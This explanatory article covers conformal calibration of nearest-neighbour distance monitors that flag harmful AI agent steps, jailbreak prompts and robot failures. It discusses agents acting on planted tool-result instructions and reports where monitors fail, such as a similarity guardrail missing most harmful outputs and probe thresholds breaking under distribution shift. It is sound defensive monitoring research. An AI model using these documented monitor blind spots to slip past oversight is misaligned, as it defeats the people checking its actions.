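# Statistical guarantees for detecting harm by distance in embedding space

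## What is a distance-based harm monitor?

A distance-based harm monitor is a program that checks the behaviour of an AI system against a stored collection of harmful examples. It turns each new output or internal state of the system into a list of numbers, measures how far that list is from those of the harmful examples, and raises an alarm when the distance is small. Engineers have built such monitors for language models (the systems behind chatbots), agents (language models that act through tools such as a browser or an email account), and robots. Part of their appeal is that engineers can cover a newly discovered harm just by adding an entry to the collection, and reviewers can look up the stored example that set off an alarm.

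The monitor's usefulness depends heavily on the distance at which the alarm goes off. If the distance is too small, the monitor misses harmful cases, and if it is too large, people have to check too many false alarms. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, can set the distance so that on average the monitor misses at most a chosen share of future harmful cases, provided those cases come from the same source as the known ones.

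### Embeddings and distances

An embedding is a vector, or ordered list of numbers, that a trained model called an encoder assigns to a text, an image or an internal state. Text encoders are trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so two differently worded requests for help with the same fraud should have embeddings that are close together.

The simplest thing to embed is text. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) passes prompts, question-and-answer pairs and conversations through a sentence encoder, a small language model that returns one vector per text. A monitor can also take the vector from inside the model it monitors. A neural network computes its output in layers, and the intermediate numbers, called activations, already form a vector. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) studies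 agents that have just read a tool result containing a planted malicious instruction. It takes the vector from layer 14 of the model Qwen2.5-7B, at the last token (word fragment) of the next request to the model, before the agent has acted on what it read. A robot's camera images can be embedded too. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) compresses images from a simulated drone's camera into vectors of 400 numbers.

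Two measures of distance are common. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance,

$$d(u,v)=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (u_i-v_i)^2},$$

while cosine distance depends only on the angle between the vectors,

$$d_{\cos}(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Which case is closest to a known harmful example can depend on how distance is measured. If the harmful example is at (3, 4) and two new cases, A and B, are at (6, 8) and (4, 3), then B is closer by Euclidean distance, at about 1.4 compared with 5 for A. But A is closer by cosine distance, at 0 compared with 1 − 24/25 = 0.04 for B, because A lies in exactly the same direction from the origin as the harmful example. The choice between these two measures matters only when vectors vary in length. Many text encoders return vectors of length one, for which the squared Euclidean distance is always twice the cosine distance, so both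 measures put cases in the same order. A third measure, Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much the reference data vary in each direction, so a small deviation counts for a lot in a direction where the data hardly vary.

### From a vector to an alarm

As a running example, suppose a company uses an agent to handle files and email for its staff. Reviewers have marked 200 harmful steps in old logs, such as a deletion nobody asked for or a password sent to an outside address. The company has stored one activation vector for each of these steps, and it wants to miss at most 5% of future harmful steps.

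*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes essentially the same short routine as the monitor's, applied to screening prompts. Its collection comes from public repositories, research datasets and red-team exercises (deliberate attempts to break a system).

1. The company stores the 200 vectors $x_1,\dots,x_{200}$ as its known harmful examples.
2. When the agent reaches a new step, the same encoder produces its vector $x$. Here that means the same model, the same layer and the same position in the text.
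3. The monitor measures the distance from $x$ to each stored vector and keeps the smallest. This is the score, $s(x)=\min_i d(x_i,x)$, and a low score is suspicious.
4. The monitor compares the score with the threshold $r$ and raises an alarm if $s(x)\le r$.

An alarm can stop the agent, call a human or switch to some safer fallback.

With Euclidean distance, the alarm region (the set of all points that trigger an alarm) is the union of 200 balls of radius $r$, one centered on each known harmful example. Raising $r$ enlarges every ball, so misses can only fall and false alarms can only rise. The monitor misses any harmful step that is farther than $r$ from all 200 examples.

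### Three kinds of score

The score in the company's routine uses only harmful examples. Its weakness is that harmless work can be very close to harmful work in embedding space. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) gives the example of malware. Someone deploying it and a security team analysing it during an authorised incident response may use much the same language, so a ball around the harmful text may well contain the harmless text too.

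A harmless-only score measures the distance to the nearest harmless example and treats a large distance as suspicious. The score is $s(x)=-\min_j d(y_j,x)$, where the $y_j$ are stored harmless examples and the minus sign keeps the convention that low means suspicious. Such a monitor needs no record of past harm, which helps when harm is rare, and it has some chance of catching a kind of harm nobody has seen. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), a current example from robotics, measures the Mahalanobis distance between a robot controller's last-layer activations and the data used in the controller's final round of training. It also checks whether successive planned movements agree, and it needs no recorded failures.

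A distance-based monitor treats anything new as suspicious. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection for general-purpose robot controllers, rejects the approach for this reason, because such robots constantly meet unfamiliar tasks and may well succeed at them. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) shows how to set an outlier detector's threshold from clean data alone, but this procedure limits only the share of clean cases that raise an alarm. A company that wants to limit misses still needs some harmful cases for calibration.

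The difference score combines both collections:

$$s(x)=\min_i d(x_i,x)-\min_j d(y_j,x).$$

The difference is negative when the nearest harmful example is closer than the nearest harmless one. Suppose two new steps both lie 1.4 from the nearest harmful example. If the first is 0.3 from the nearest harmless example, it scores 1.1; if the second is 4 from the nearest harmless example, it scores −2.6. The harmful-only score is the same for both. Several existing detectors use the same idea in different forms. One of the baselines in *SAFE* is the difference with its sign reversed, averaged over several neighbours. Qiu and Li group the examples into clusters, keep only the cluster centres, and convert the distances $d_h$ (nearest harmful centre) and $d_b$ (nearest harmless centre) into a number between 0 and 1. Their formula simplifies to $1/(1+e^{(d_h-d_b)/T})$, where the constant $T$ sets how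 sharply the number changes, so the result depends only on the difference. Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Jaggi (2021), in *Exact Optimization of Conformal Predictors via Incremental and Decremental Learning*, describe a version that divides one distance by the other.

Feldman and colleagues compared all three scores on the same data. They simulated a drone whose steering program did not know where the obstacles were. It crashed in 52% of demonstration flights. In each of 20 repetitions, they collected 25 new crashes along with the safe flights recorded on the way, set the thresholds by conformal prediction, and tested on 500 flights. All three scores kept undetected crashes within the intended limit. The difference score raised the fewest false alarms across the range of settings, while the harmless-only score did poorly on this measure because new flights often started far from any recorded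 safe flight. One simulated drone is weak evidence about office agents, but a harmless-only score seems likely to have the same problem with an agent that gets new harmless tasks every day.

### Error rates and the assumptions behind them

Suppose the company's agent takes 10,000 steps in a week and 20 of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, is 0.2%. If the monitor raises an alarm on 19 of the 20, the miss rate for the week is 1 in 20, or 5%. Coverage is the probability that a new harmful case falls inside the alarm region, which is one minus the long-run miss rate. Based on this week's figures, coverage is about 95%. If the monitor also raises an alarm on 499 of the 9,980 harmless steps, the false-alarm rate is 5%.

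Only 19 of the 518 alarms the staff face are real, about one in 27, even though both error rates look modest. Unlike the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, the workload depends on how common harm is.

Measured error rates can be much worse. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested DonkeyRail, a public guardrail that flags agent outputs by text similarity, on 19 outputs that could make other agents carry out unwanted actions and 192 legitimate replies. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 8 of the 19 (42%) and flagged 70 of the legitimate replies (36%). At a stricter threshold, chosen to reduce false alarms, it flagged only 15 legitimate replies but caught only one of the 19. When a score separates the two groups this poorly, changing the threshold only reduces one type of error by increasing the other.

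Any statement about future error rates needs an assumption that links the future to the past. The usual one is that the data are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every case comes from the same source and no case influences another, as with repeated rolls of one die. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption. Cherubin and colleagues call data exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. Cards in a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because every order is equally likely but an ace on top makes a second ace less likely. For the company, exchangeability means that if someone shuffled the next harmful step in with the 200 known ones, nobody could identify the new one from the vectors with better than a 1 in 201 chance. The assumption fails if the 200 steps all come from email work and the agent then starts handling payments.

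A result is distribution-free if it holds whatever distribution the data come from, so long as the data are exchangeable. For example, the last of ten exchangeable measurements has a 1 in 10 chance of being the largest (ties aside), whatever the shape of their distribution. The rule that about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the average is not distribution-free, because it assumes a bell-shaped curve. Distribution-free results matter for embeddings because nobody knows how harmful cases are distributed in a space of several hundred dimensions.

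### Thresholds without a stated error rate

Many thresholds come from convention. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) searched agent software for code that compares a cosine similarity (one minus the cosine distance) with a fixed constant. The auditors read 11 candidates and confirmed 9, with constants from 0.30 to 0.95. Most of the named examples decide everyday matters, such as whether a document is redundant or whether a cached answer will do, but a harm monitor could use a fixed threshold, such as 0.8, in the same way. Similarity scores depend on the encoder, so the monitor's miss rate at 0.8 is unknown until someone measures how harmful cases score with that encoder.

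A more careful engineer tries several thresholds on labelled test cases and keeps the most accurate. Accuracy is the share of cases the monitor gets right, and with base rate $b$, miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $f$ it equals $1-bm-(1-b)f$. In the company's week, the monitor that caught 19 of 20 harmful steps made 500 errors, for an accuracy of 95%. A monitor that never raises an alarm makes 20 errors and scores 99.8%. So at a low base rate, the useless monitor has the higher accuracy. Test sets with about as many harmful as harmless cases hide this problem without solving it. Qiu and Li, whose test sets were between 52% and 63% harmful, chose their threshold for accuracy rather than for a target miss rate, and the miss rate ranged from 4.7% to 23.1% depending on the dataset.

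Suppose the company targets the miss rate directly, adjusting the threshold until the monitor misses exactly 1 of 20 harmful test cases. That miss rate may not hold for other cases, because the company fitted the threshold to these 20. Even with a threshold fixed beforehand, a monitor that really misses 15% of harmful cases would miss at most one of 20 test cases about 18% of the time. Testing on the 200 stored examples would be even worse. Each is at distance zero from itself, so the monitor would appear to miss nothing at any threshold.

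Good ranking also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will work at a given threshold. Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Gao tested monitors that classify activation vectors with a trained formula, and one of them had an AUROC of 0.92. With its threshold set for at most 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction on at least one of ten attempts. Other monitors in the same test had thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10%, but their false alarm rates were 18.7% to 20.0%. Gao had set these thresholds with a sound statistical rule on 100 harmless cases, and calculated that for one of the monitors, chance alone would produce such a large excess less than 0.2% of the time. More likely, the calibration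 and test cases came from different distributions, so they were not exchangeable.

Setting the threshold from the scores of harmful cases comes closer to what the company wants. *The Entanglement Wall* did this with 100 harmful requests. Higher scores were more suspicious in that paper, so it set the threshold at the fifth percentile, where about 95 of the 100 requests would raise an alarm. That count covers only the requests already scored. Conformal prediction extends the reasoning to a new harmful request by treating it as one more member of the same group.

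### Deep k-nearest neighbours and what followed

Conformal prediction used nearest-neighbour distances before deep learning became dominant. Cherubin and colleagues trace their use for anomaly detection to 2010. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) was an early attempt to apply them to a neural network's internal activations, in order to judge when an image classifier's answer should be believed. For a new image, the method finds the 75 training images with the closest activations at each layer, measured by cosine similarity. It then takes a candidate label, such as "stop sign", and counts the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. A high count means the training data give the candidate label little support.

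The conformal step compares this count with the counts for 750 labelled images (850 for traffic signs) set aside for calibration, each computed using the image's true label. A label's empirical p-value is the share of calibration images with a count at least as high as the new image's count for that label. The method predicts the label with the largest p-value and reports that p-value as the prediction's "credibility". On images unlike the training data, credibility fell below 10%, while the network's own confidence was 20% to 50%. Low credibility indicates that an input is unusual, which doesn't mean it is harmful, so in the terms used above, the method is closer to a harmless-only score than to a search for known harm.

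*VLA-Scope* (2026) surveys later monitors for robots. Some compare a run with successful past runs and calibrate on the successes, while others train a small network or a linear formula on the controller's activations to predict failure. For language models, Qiu and Li review detectors including one that models only acceptable prompts and another that compares each query with a fixed codebook of known jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Few of these monitors were designed to limit misses. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) had pursued that aim for robot warning systems, seeking to keep the share of situations that need an alert but don't get one below a chosen level. In 2025, Feldman and colleagues combined that aim with the nearest-neighbour score. Their monitor measures the distance to known unsafe states, and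 its user picks the miss rate in advance.

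## How does conformal calibration turn a distance into a guarantee?

Conformal calibration sets the threshold for a chosen miss rate based on where the next harmful case's score could rank among the scores of known harmful cases.

### The rank argument

Suppose the company has scored four harmful steps, at distances 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.1, and a fifth harmful step is about to arrive. If the five are exchangeable, the new distance has a 1 in 5 chance of being the largest, so a threshold of 1.1 has a 4 in 5 chance of catching the new step.

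The general argument has the same form. Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be the calibration scores and $s_{n+1}$ the score of the new case, and suppose at first that no two are equal.

1. Sort all $n+1$ scores. The new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $n+1$, so its rank is $k$ or lower with probability $k/(n+1)$.
2. Let $s_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ calibration scores. The new score has rank $k$ or lower exactly when fewer than $k$ calibration scores are below it, which happens exactly when it is below $s_{(k)}$.
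3. A monitor with its threshold at $s_{(k)}$ therefore catches the new case with probability $k/(n+1)$.
4. To miss at most a share $\varepsilon$, the monitor needs $k/(n+1)\ge 1-\varepsilon$. The smallest whole number that achieves this is $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.

Equal scores can only help, because a new score that ties with the threshold also raises an alarm. So in general

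$$P\big(s_{n+1}\le s_{(k)}\big)\;\ge\;\frac{k}{n+1}\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon .$$

Rounding up adds less than $1/(n+1)$ to the coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates show that, without ties, coverage lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon+1/(n+1)$, so it exceeds the target only slightly when there are many calibration cases.

### Splitting the known harmful examples

The company cannot apply this argument directly to its 200 stored examples, because the nearest stored example to each of them is itself, at distance zero, which is not true of a new step. The usual remedy is to split the examples at random. One hundred become reference examples, and the score $s(x)$ is now the distance from $x$ to the nearest of them. The other 100 form the calibration set, and the monitor scores each of them as if it were a new step.

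With $n=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the formula gives $k=\lceil 101\times 0.95\rceil=\lceil 95.95\rceil=96$. The company sorts the 100 calibration distances and uses the 96th smallest as its threshold. If there are no ties, the next harmful step raises an alarm with probability 96/101, so the miss rate is 5/101, or 4.95%. Using the 95th smallest distance would catch 95 of the 100 calibration steps, but the miss rate for the next harmful step would be 6/101, or 5.9%, which is above the 5% limit.

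This procedure is called split conformal prediction. It works because the reference examples fix the score function before any calibration case is used, and applying one fixed function to exchangeable cases gives exchangeable scores. The limit on misses therefore holds even if the encoder is poor, the distance is badly chosen, or the harmful steps form several unrelated clusters, although each of these can affect false alarms. The difference score also works, so long as the company picks its harmless reference examples without looking at the calibration set.

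The drawback is that only half of the harmful examples now serve as references, so a typical harmful step is farther from the nearest one and the threshold has to be larger. Using all 200 examples both as references and for calibration requires a different argument. The 4.95% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the miss rate with the company's particular 100 steps may be higher or lower.

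### Which error the calibration limits

The rank argument limits errors on whichever group supplied the calibration scores, harmful or not. Suppose the company calibrated on all its labelled steps together and asked for the correct label 95% of the time. The monitor that never raises an alarm would meet that target, because it is correct on 99.8% of steps. To limit misses, the company has to calibrate on harmful steps alone. Statisticians call this separate calibration of each class Mondrian, or class-conditional, conformal prediction.

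Calibrating on harmless steps limits false alarms instead. Suppose the company measures the distance from each of 100 harmless steps to its nearest harmful reference example, and raises an alarm only when a new step's distance is smaller than the fifth smallest of these. If the new step is harmless, its distance is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101 when added to the other 100. Only the lowest five ranks set off the alarm, so the false-alarm rate is 5/101.

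The two thresholds will usually differ. Suppose the 96th smallest harmful distance is 1.8 and the fifth smallest harmless distance is 1.2. A threshold of 1.8 keeps misses below 5%, but if 30 of the 100 harmless calibration steps are closer than 1.8, it also raises an alarm on roughly 30% of harmless work. A threshold just under 1.2 keeps false alarms below 5%, but if only 60 of the 100 harmful calibration steps are that close, it misses about 40% of harm. No threshold meets both targets with this score. If the harmful distance were smaller than the harmless one, any threshold between them would meet both.

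### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value expresses the rank of a new score as a fraction. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, define it for calibration on clean data, which here means harmless steps. If their scores are $t_1,\dots,t_m$, then

$$p_{\text{harmless}}(x)=\frac{1+\#\{j: t_j\le s(x)\}}{m+1},$$

where # means "the number of". The value is small when $x$ is closer to known harm than nearly all harmless calibration steps are. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever $p_{\text{harmless}}(x)\le\alpha$ has a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$.

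For calibration on harmful steps the inequality turns round:

$$p_{\text{harmful}}(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

The p-value is small when $x$ is farther from the reference examples than nearly all harmful calibration steps. The monitor stays silent when the p-value is at most $\varepsilon$ and raises an alarm otherwise. In the company's case this is the same rule as before, because if a step's distance exceeds the 96th smallest calibration distance, at most four calibration distances are at least as large, so its p-value is at most 5/101.

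The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the new case itself. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) leaves it out, which makes little difference with a large calibration set. With 100 harmless steps, though, leaving it out would give a p-value of zero to any new step closer to known harm than all 100, and a harmless step has a 1 in 101 chance of being that close.

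With the correction, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, call this a critical limitation when data are scarce. If the company wanted at most 0.5% false alarms and had 100 harmless calibration steps, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/101, or about 1%, so the monitor would never raise an alarm. If there were too few harmful calibration steps, $p_{\text{harmful}}$ would never fall to $\varepsilon$, so the alarm would always be on.

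A p-value is not the probability that a step is harmful or harmless, because it does not account for the base rate of harmful steps. Suppose a step is closer to known harm than all 100 harmless calibration steps, so that $p_{\text{harmless}}=1/101$, or about 0.01. In a week with 9,980 harmless steps and 20 harmful ones, about 99 of the harmless steps will have a p-value this low by chance. Even if all 20 harmful steps also have one, only 20 of the 119 steps, or 17%, are harmful, not 99%.

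Cai and Koutsoukos list three possible explanations for a low p-value from a monitor calibrated on normal data: the case may be a rare one from the usual source, it may come from a different source, or the data may not have met the method's assumptions.

### Conformal anomaly detection

Much of the research on conformal monitors calibrates on normal cases, which are far easier to collect than harmful ones. Laxhammar and Falkman (2010), in *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data*, applied the idea to ships, and Hennhöfer and Preisach trace the name "conformal anomaly detection" to work on maritime surveillance. A year later, Laxhammar and Falkman (2011), in *Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance*, proposed a nearest-neighbour version for whole paths. (The Hausdorff distance measures how far apart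 two paths are where they match worst.)

The same approach also applies to neural networks. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, turn the scores of existing outlier detectors into conformal p-values. One score they discuss is the distance to the nearest neighbour in an intermediate layer of a network, which is the same as the harmless-only score. They describe outlier detection research as the source of the scores and conformal prediction as the way to interpret them.

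Cai and Koutsoukos tested conformal anomaly detection in a driving simulator. In one test, simulated rain made a car's emergency braking system misjudge distances, and their detector noticed the unfamiliar images in less than a second, with very few false alarms. They trained networks to produce the scores because storing and searching the training images for nearest-neighbour distances would have been too slow. They also found that raising an alarm on a single small p-value can make a detector oversensitive, so they combined the p-values of successive images. A company with a few hundred stored vectors doesn't have the storage problem, but if an agent takes 10,000 steps a week, an alarm based on single steps has many chances to go off wrongly.

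If the company reviews a week's steps in one batch, it may care more about the share of its alarms that are false. In the week described earlier, that was 499 of 518. The expected value of this share is the false discovery rate, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a standard way to limit it. The reviewer sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th p-value is at most $i\alpha/N$, and flags the first $i$ cases. Conformal p-values that share a calibration set are not independent, which could break the procedure. Bates and colleagues proved that it still keeps the false discovery rate at or below $\alpha$ on average, provided the harmless cases are independent of one another and of the calibration data. Steps from a single task may well depend on one another.

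Other standard methods do fail, such as Fisher's test, which combines many p-values to decide whether a batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues calculated that with large samples and three times as many new cases as calibration cases, a Fisher test meant to falsely flag 5% of clean batches flags 20.5% of them.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also needs far more calibration data. To flag 20 of 10,000 steps with a false discovery rate of at most 10%, it needs 20 p-values no larger than 20 × 0.1/10,000, or 0.0002. A p-value can be that small only with at least 4,999 harmless calibration steps. The company could probably find that many in its logs, since almost everything the agent does is harmless.

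### Adding labelled harmful examples

A monitor calibrated on harmless cases can also use known harmful ones. The obvious way is to train a classifier on both groups and calibrate its output on harmless cases held out from training. This correctly limits false alarms, but Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022) found in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers* that it often detects fewer outliers than a model trained on normal cases alone, especially when the data have many dimensions and outliers are scarce. Both conditions hold for embeddings of harmful agent steps.

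Their alternative keeps the two sources of evidence apart until the end. In the company's terms, it works as follows.

1. One model scores how typical a step is of harmless work, and a harmless calibration set turns the score into a p-value $u_0$. A low $u_0$ means that the step is unlike harmless work.
2. A second model scores how typical the step is of known harm, and a harmful calibration set gives $u_1$. A low $u_1$ means that the step is unlike known harm.
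3. The monitor computes the ratio $u_0/u_1$. A step with $u_0=0.05$ and $u_1=0.5$ gets 0.1, while a step with the same $u_0$ and $u_1=0.02$ gets 2.5 and looks much less suspicious.
4. The ratio is not itself a valid p-value, because its two parts depend on each other. So the monitor computes the same ratio for every harmless calibration step and ranks the new ratio among them.

The last step restores the guarantee, and it requires only that the harmless steps be exchangeable. The false-alarm rate stays within its limit even if the harmful examples are old, come from a different agent, or are a biased selection. The harmful examples affect only how much harm the monitor catches, and the method puts no limit on misses.

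The harmful examples help if they separate the groups well enough. Under some simplifying assumptions, Liang and colleagues show that the ratio improves detection when the average $u_1$ of harmless cases is below about $1/\ln(n_1+1)$, where $n_1$ is the number of labelled outliers. With 100 labelled outliers, the limit is roughly 0.22. The company could check this on its own logs before adopting the method.

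In one simulation with 1,000 dimensions, the outliers looked more typical than the normal cases, so monitors that flagged unusual cases caught almost nothing, even with the best model chosen in hindsight. The new method could use the labelled outliers to detect the reversal and flip the sign of the score. A company using a score built only from harmless examples could not discover such a problem without some harmful examples to test on.

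In another of their simulations, the researchers computed p-values with many models, up to 100 in each family, and kept the model that flagged the most test cases. Each model alone respected the 10% limit on false alarms, but the chosen one exceeded it because the choice favoured models that happened to raise too many alarms. A company that tries several encoders runs the same risk, which it can avoid by choosing its encoder, layer and distance on separate data before it calibrates. Liang and colleagues also allow selection on the calibration data, as long as the selection rule treats the new case and the harmless calibration cases identically.

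### Warning systems calibrated on unsafe cases

The company mainly wants to limit misses, and the closest precedent is in robotics. Because examples of unsafe situations are expensive to collect, Rachel Luo and colleagues at Stanford asked in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* whether 30 of them could be enough to set up a warning system with a provable miss rate of 5%.

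In their set-up, a model predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, and the prediction gets a safety score, where a low score means danger. Each calibration case has a record of what actually happened. The method keeps only the cases that turned out to be unsafe and ranks the new score among their scores, so safe cases don't affect the threshold. The method rounds down where the formula above rounds up, so its proven limit on the miss rate is $\varepsilon+1/(n+1)$ for $n$ unsafe cases. They compensate by aiming for a miss rate that is $1/(n+1)$ lower. With 100 unsafe cases and a 5% target, both methods then set the threshold at the 96th smallest score.

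With 30 unsafe cases, the threshold is the largest of the 30 scores, and the miss rate averaged over calibration sets is 1/31, or 3.2%. That average is below 5%, but catching 30 out of 30 unsafe cases would not prove that one particular warning system misses less than 5%, since a system that misses exactly 5% catches 30 in a row about 21% of the time.

The first experiment tested driver alerts. A forecasting program predicted how nearby road users would move, and the score was the predicted distance to the nearest one, weighted so that those in the car's path counted as closer. The researchers used two collections of real driving data, one with 952 scenes from Boston and Singapore and the other with about 16,000 scenes. They drew only one trajectory from each scene because events within a scene are related. The calibration sets had 50 to 70 unsafe cases in the first collection and about 50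 in the second. Over 100 random splits, the average miss rate stayed within the proven limit and within one or two percentage points of the target. The false-alarm rate was well below 1% in the first collection. Deleting safe cases from the calibration data, which made danger look more common than it was, had little effect, as the theory predicts.

The second experiment used a robot gripper and a network that predicts the probability that the gripper will pick up an object. This probability was the score, and failed picks were the unsafe cases. The data came from synthetic objects, with half for calibration and half for testing.

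| Experiment | Target miss rate | Measured miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alerts, Boston and Singapore | 5% | within the proven limit | well below 1% |
| Robot grasping | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Robot grasping | 10% | 10% | 4% |

These results confirm the mathematics more than they test the method's main assumption, which is that calibration and test cases are exchangeable. The researchers ensured this by pooling the driving data and shuffling them before each split. Testing the warnings on driving data collected a year after calibration would be a harder test.

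Luo and colleagues also describe the variation between splits as very low. But for a 6% target in the larger driving collection, they report a variance of 0.0014, which is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half the target. Some of this variation must come from the small number of unsafe cases in each test split, but a company with a single calibration set still can't expect its miss rate to be as close to the target as the averages are.

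### An alarm that is always on

A monitor that raises an alarm on every step never misses a harmful one, so it satisfies any limit on the miss rate without calibration, embeddings or data, but it is useless. A monitor that ignores the step and raises an alarm at random 95% of the time is also useless, although its miss rate is exactly 5%.

Luo and colleagues showed that a conformally calibrated detector can keep its guarantee while flagging most harmless cases. They gradually replaced the grasping network's prediction with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the proven limit throughout, but the false-alarm rate rose with every increase in noise. It reached 90% to 95%, depending on the target miss rate, when only random numbers were left. If a score carries no information about harm, a threshold that flags 95% of harmful cases also flags 95% of harmless ones.

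The limit on misses therefore gives no evidence that the embedding separates harm from ordinary work. To test that, the company has to run the calibrated monitor on harmless steps and count the alarms. If it also wants a guarantee on false alarms, it can turn the count into a conformal limit, but one threshold may not satisfy both limits.

A good score does not help if there are too few harmful cases. Luo and colleagues proved that if a warning rule uses only the order of the scores and guarantees a miss rate of at most $\varepsilon$ from $n$ harmful cases, its false-alarm rate is at least $1-(n+1)\varepsilon$. With ten harmful cases and a 5% target, a monitor that uses the largest of the ten scores as its threshold still misses 1 in 11 harmful cases, or 9.1%. To reach 5%, it has to raise an alarm regardless of the score 45% of the time, so at least 45% of harmless cases will set it off.

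## Can the known harmful examples also set the threshold?

Splitting the known harmful examples is most limiting when there are few of them. If a company has 20 harmful steps and keeps ten for calibration, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1 in 11, or 9.1%, and its monitor has only the other ten to search. If it could use all 20 for both calibration and search, the lowest rate would be 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The driver alerts in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* avoided this problem because a separate forecasting program produced the score, so every unsafe case could be used for calibration. A nearest-neighbour monitor uses the harmful examples to compute the score, but Feldman and colleagues proved that the same examples can also set the threshold, provided each one is left out when its own score is computed.

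### Leaving each example out

Each stored step is at distance zero from itself, so calibrating against the full collection would give a threshold of zero, which catches only exact copies of known harmful steps.

The remedy is to measure each example against the others:

$$\alpha_i=\min_{j\neq i} d(x_j,x_i).$$

The company sorts these leave-one-out distances and takes the $k$-th smallest as its threshold $r$. As before, $k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$, but $N$ is now the number of all known harmful examples.

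The rank argument may no longer work, because it needs the new score to be exchangeable with the calibration scores. The monitor compares a new step with 200 examples, while each $\alpha_i$ comes from a comparison with 199. A search through more examples tends to find a closer one, so new harmful steps will tend to have slightly smaller distances than the $\alpha_i$. That should make the threshold too large, which leads to fewer missed harmful steps. The proof makes this intuition rigorous by using an older method in which every comparison uses the same number of examples.

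### Full conformal prediction

In full conformal prediction, the company adds each new step $x$ to the 200 known examples before computing any distances. It then finds the distance from each of the 201 steps to the nearest of the other 200. Let $s_i^x$ be this distance for known example $i$, and $s(x)$ the distance for the new step. The calculation treats all 201 steps alike, so if the new step is harmful and exchangeable with the known examples, the distances are exchangeable too. By the rank argument, $s(x)$ is then at most the $k$-th smallest of the $s_i^x$ with probability at least $k/(N+1)$.

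The drawback is that the threshold now depends on the step being examined, so the company would have to recompute it every time the agent acted, and nobody could describe the alarm region in advance. If the company used a trained classifier instead of the distance, it would have to train $N+1$ models for each new step.

Cherubin and colleagues reduced this computation for nearest-neighbour scores. Their program stores the distances among the known examples and updates an example's score only if the new case is among its nearest neighbours. With 100,000 examples, one prediction took 0.63 seconds instead of about two hours.

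They also found that splitting made predictions less precise than full conformal prediction, even with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They measured this by adding up the p-values that a method gives to every digit except its best guess, so a lower total is better. For a score based only on distances to images of the same digit, which is the closest match to the harmful-only score, the total was 0.050 with full conformal prediction and 0.057 with splitting. For the ratio of the two nearest distances, the totals were 0.00047 and 0.00065.

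### One threshold for every new case

Feldman and colleagues showed that when the score is the distance to the single nearest example, the company can skip the updates and use the fixed threshold $r=\alpha_{(k)}$. The proof has four steps.

1. Adding $x$ gives each known example one more possible neighbour. Its nearest distance becomes $s_i^x=\min\{\alpha_i,\,d(x,x_i)\}$, which is never larger than $\alpha_i$.
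2. If every number in a list stays the same or falls, the $k$-th smallest also stays the same or falls. So $s^x_{(k)}\le\alpha_{(k)}=r$.
3. Whenever full conformal prediction would raise an alarm, $s(x)\le s^x_{(k)}\le r$, so the monitor with the fixed threshold raises one too. Its alarm region therefore contains the full conformal region.
4. The full conformal region catches a new harmful case with probability at least $k/(N+1)$, so the larger region does as well:

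$$P\big(s(x_{N+1})\le r\big)\;\ge\;\frac{k}{N+1}\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon .$$

For a symmetric distance, such as Euclidean or cosine distance, the two regions are identical. The new case lowers example $i$'s score only when $d(x,x_i)<\alpha_i$, and the lowered score is $d(x,x_i)$. The new case's own score $s(x)$ is its distance to the nearest example, so it is at most $d(x,x_i)$. The new case's score is therefore no larger than example $i$'s, both before and after the update. The ranking depends only on these comparisons, so the update doesn't change it.

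For example, suppose the known harmful cases are points on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and the target miss rate is 40%. The leave-one-out distances are 1, 1, 2 and 4. The rank is $k=\lceil 5\times 0.6\rceil=3$, so the threshold is the third-smallest distance, $r=2$. The alarm region consists of all points within 2 of a known case, which is the interval from −2 to 9.

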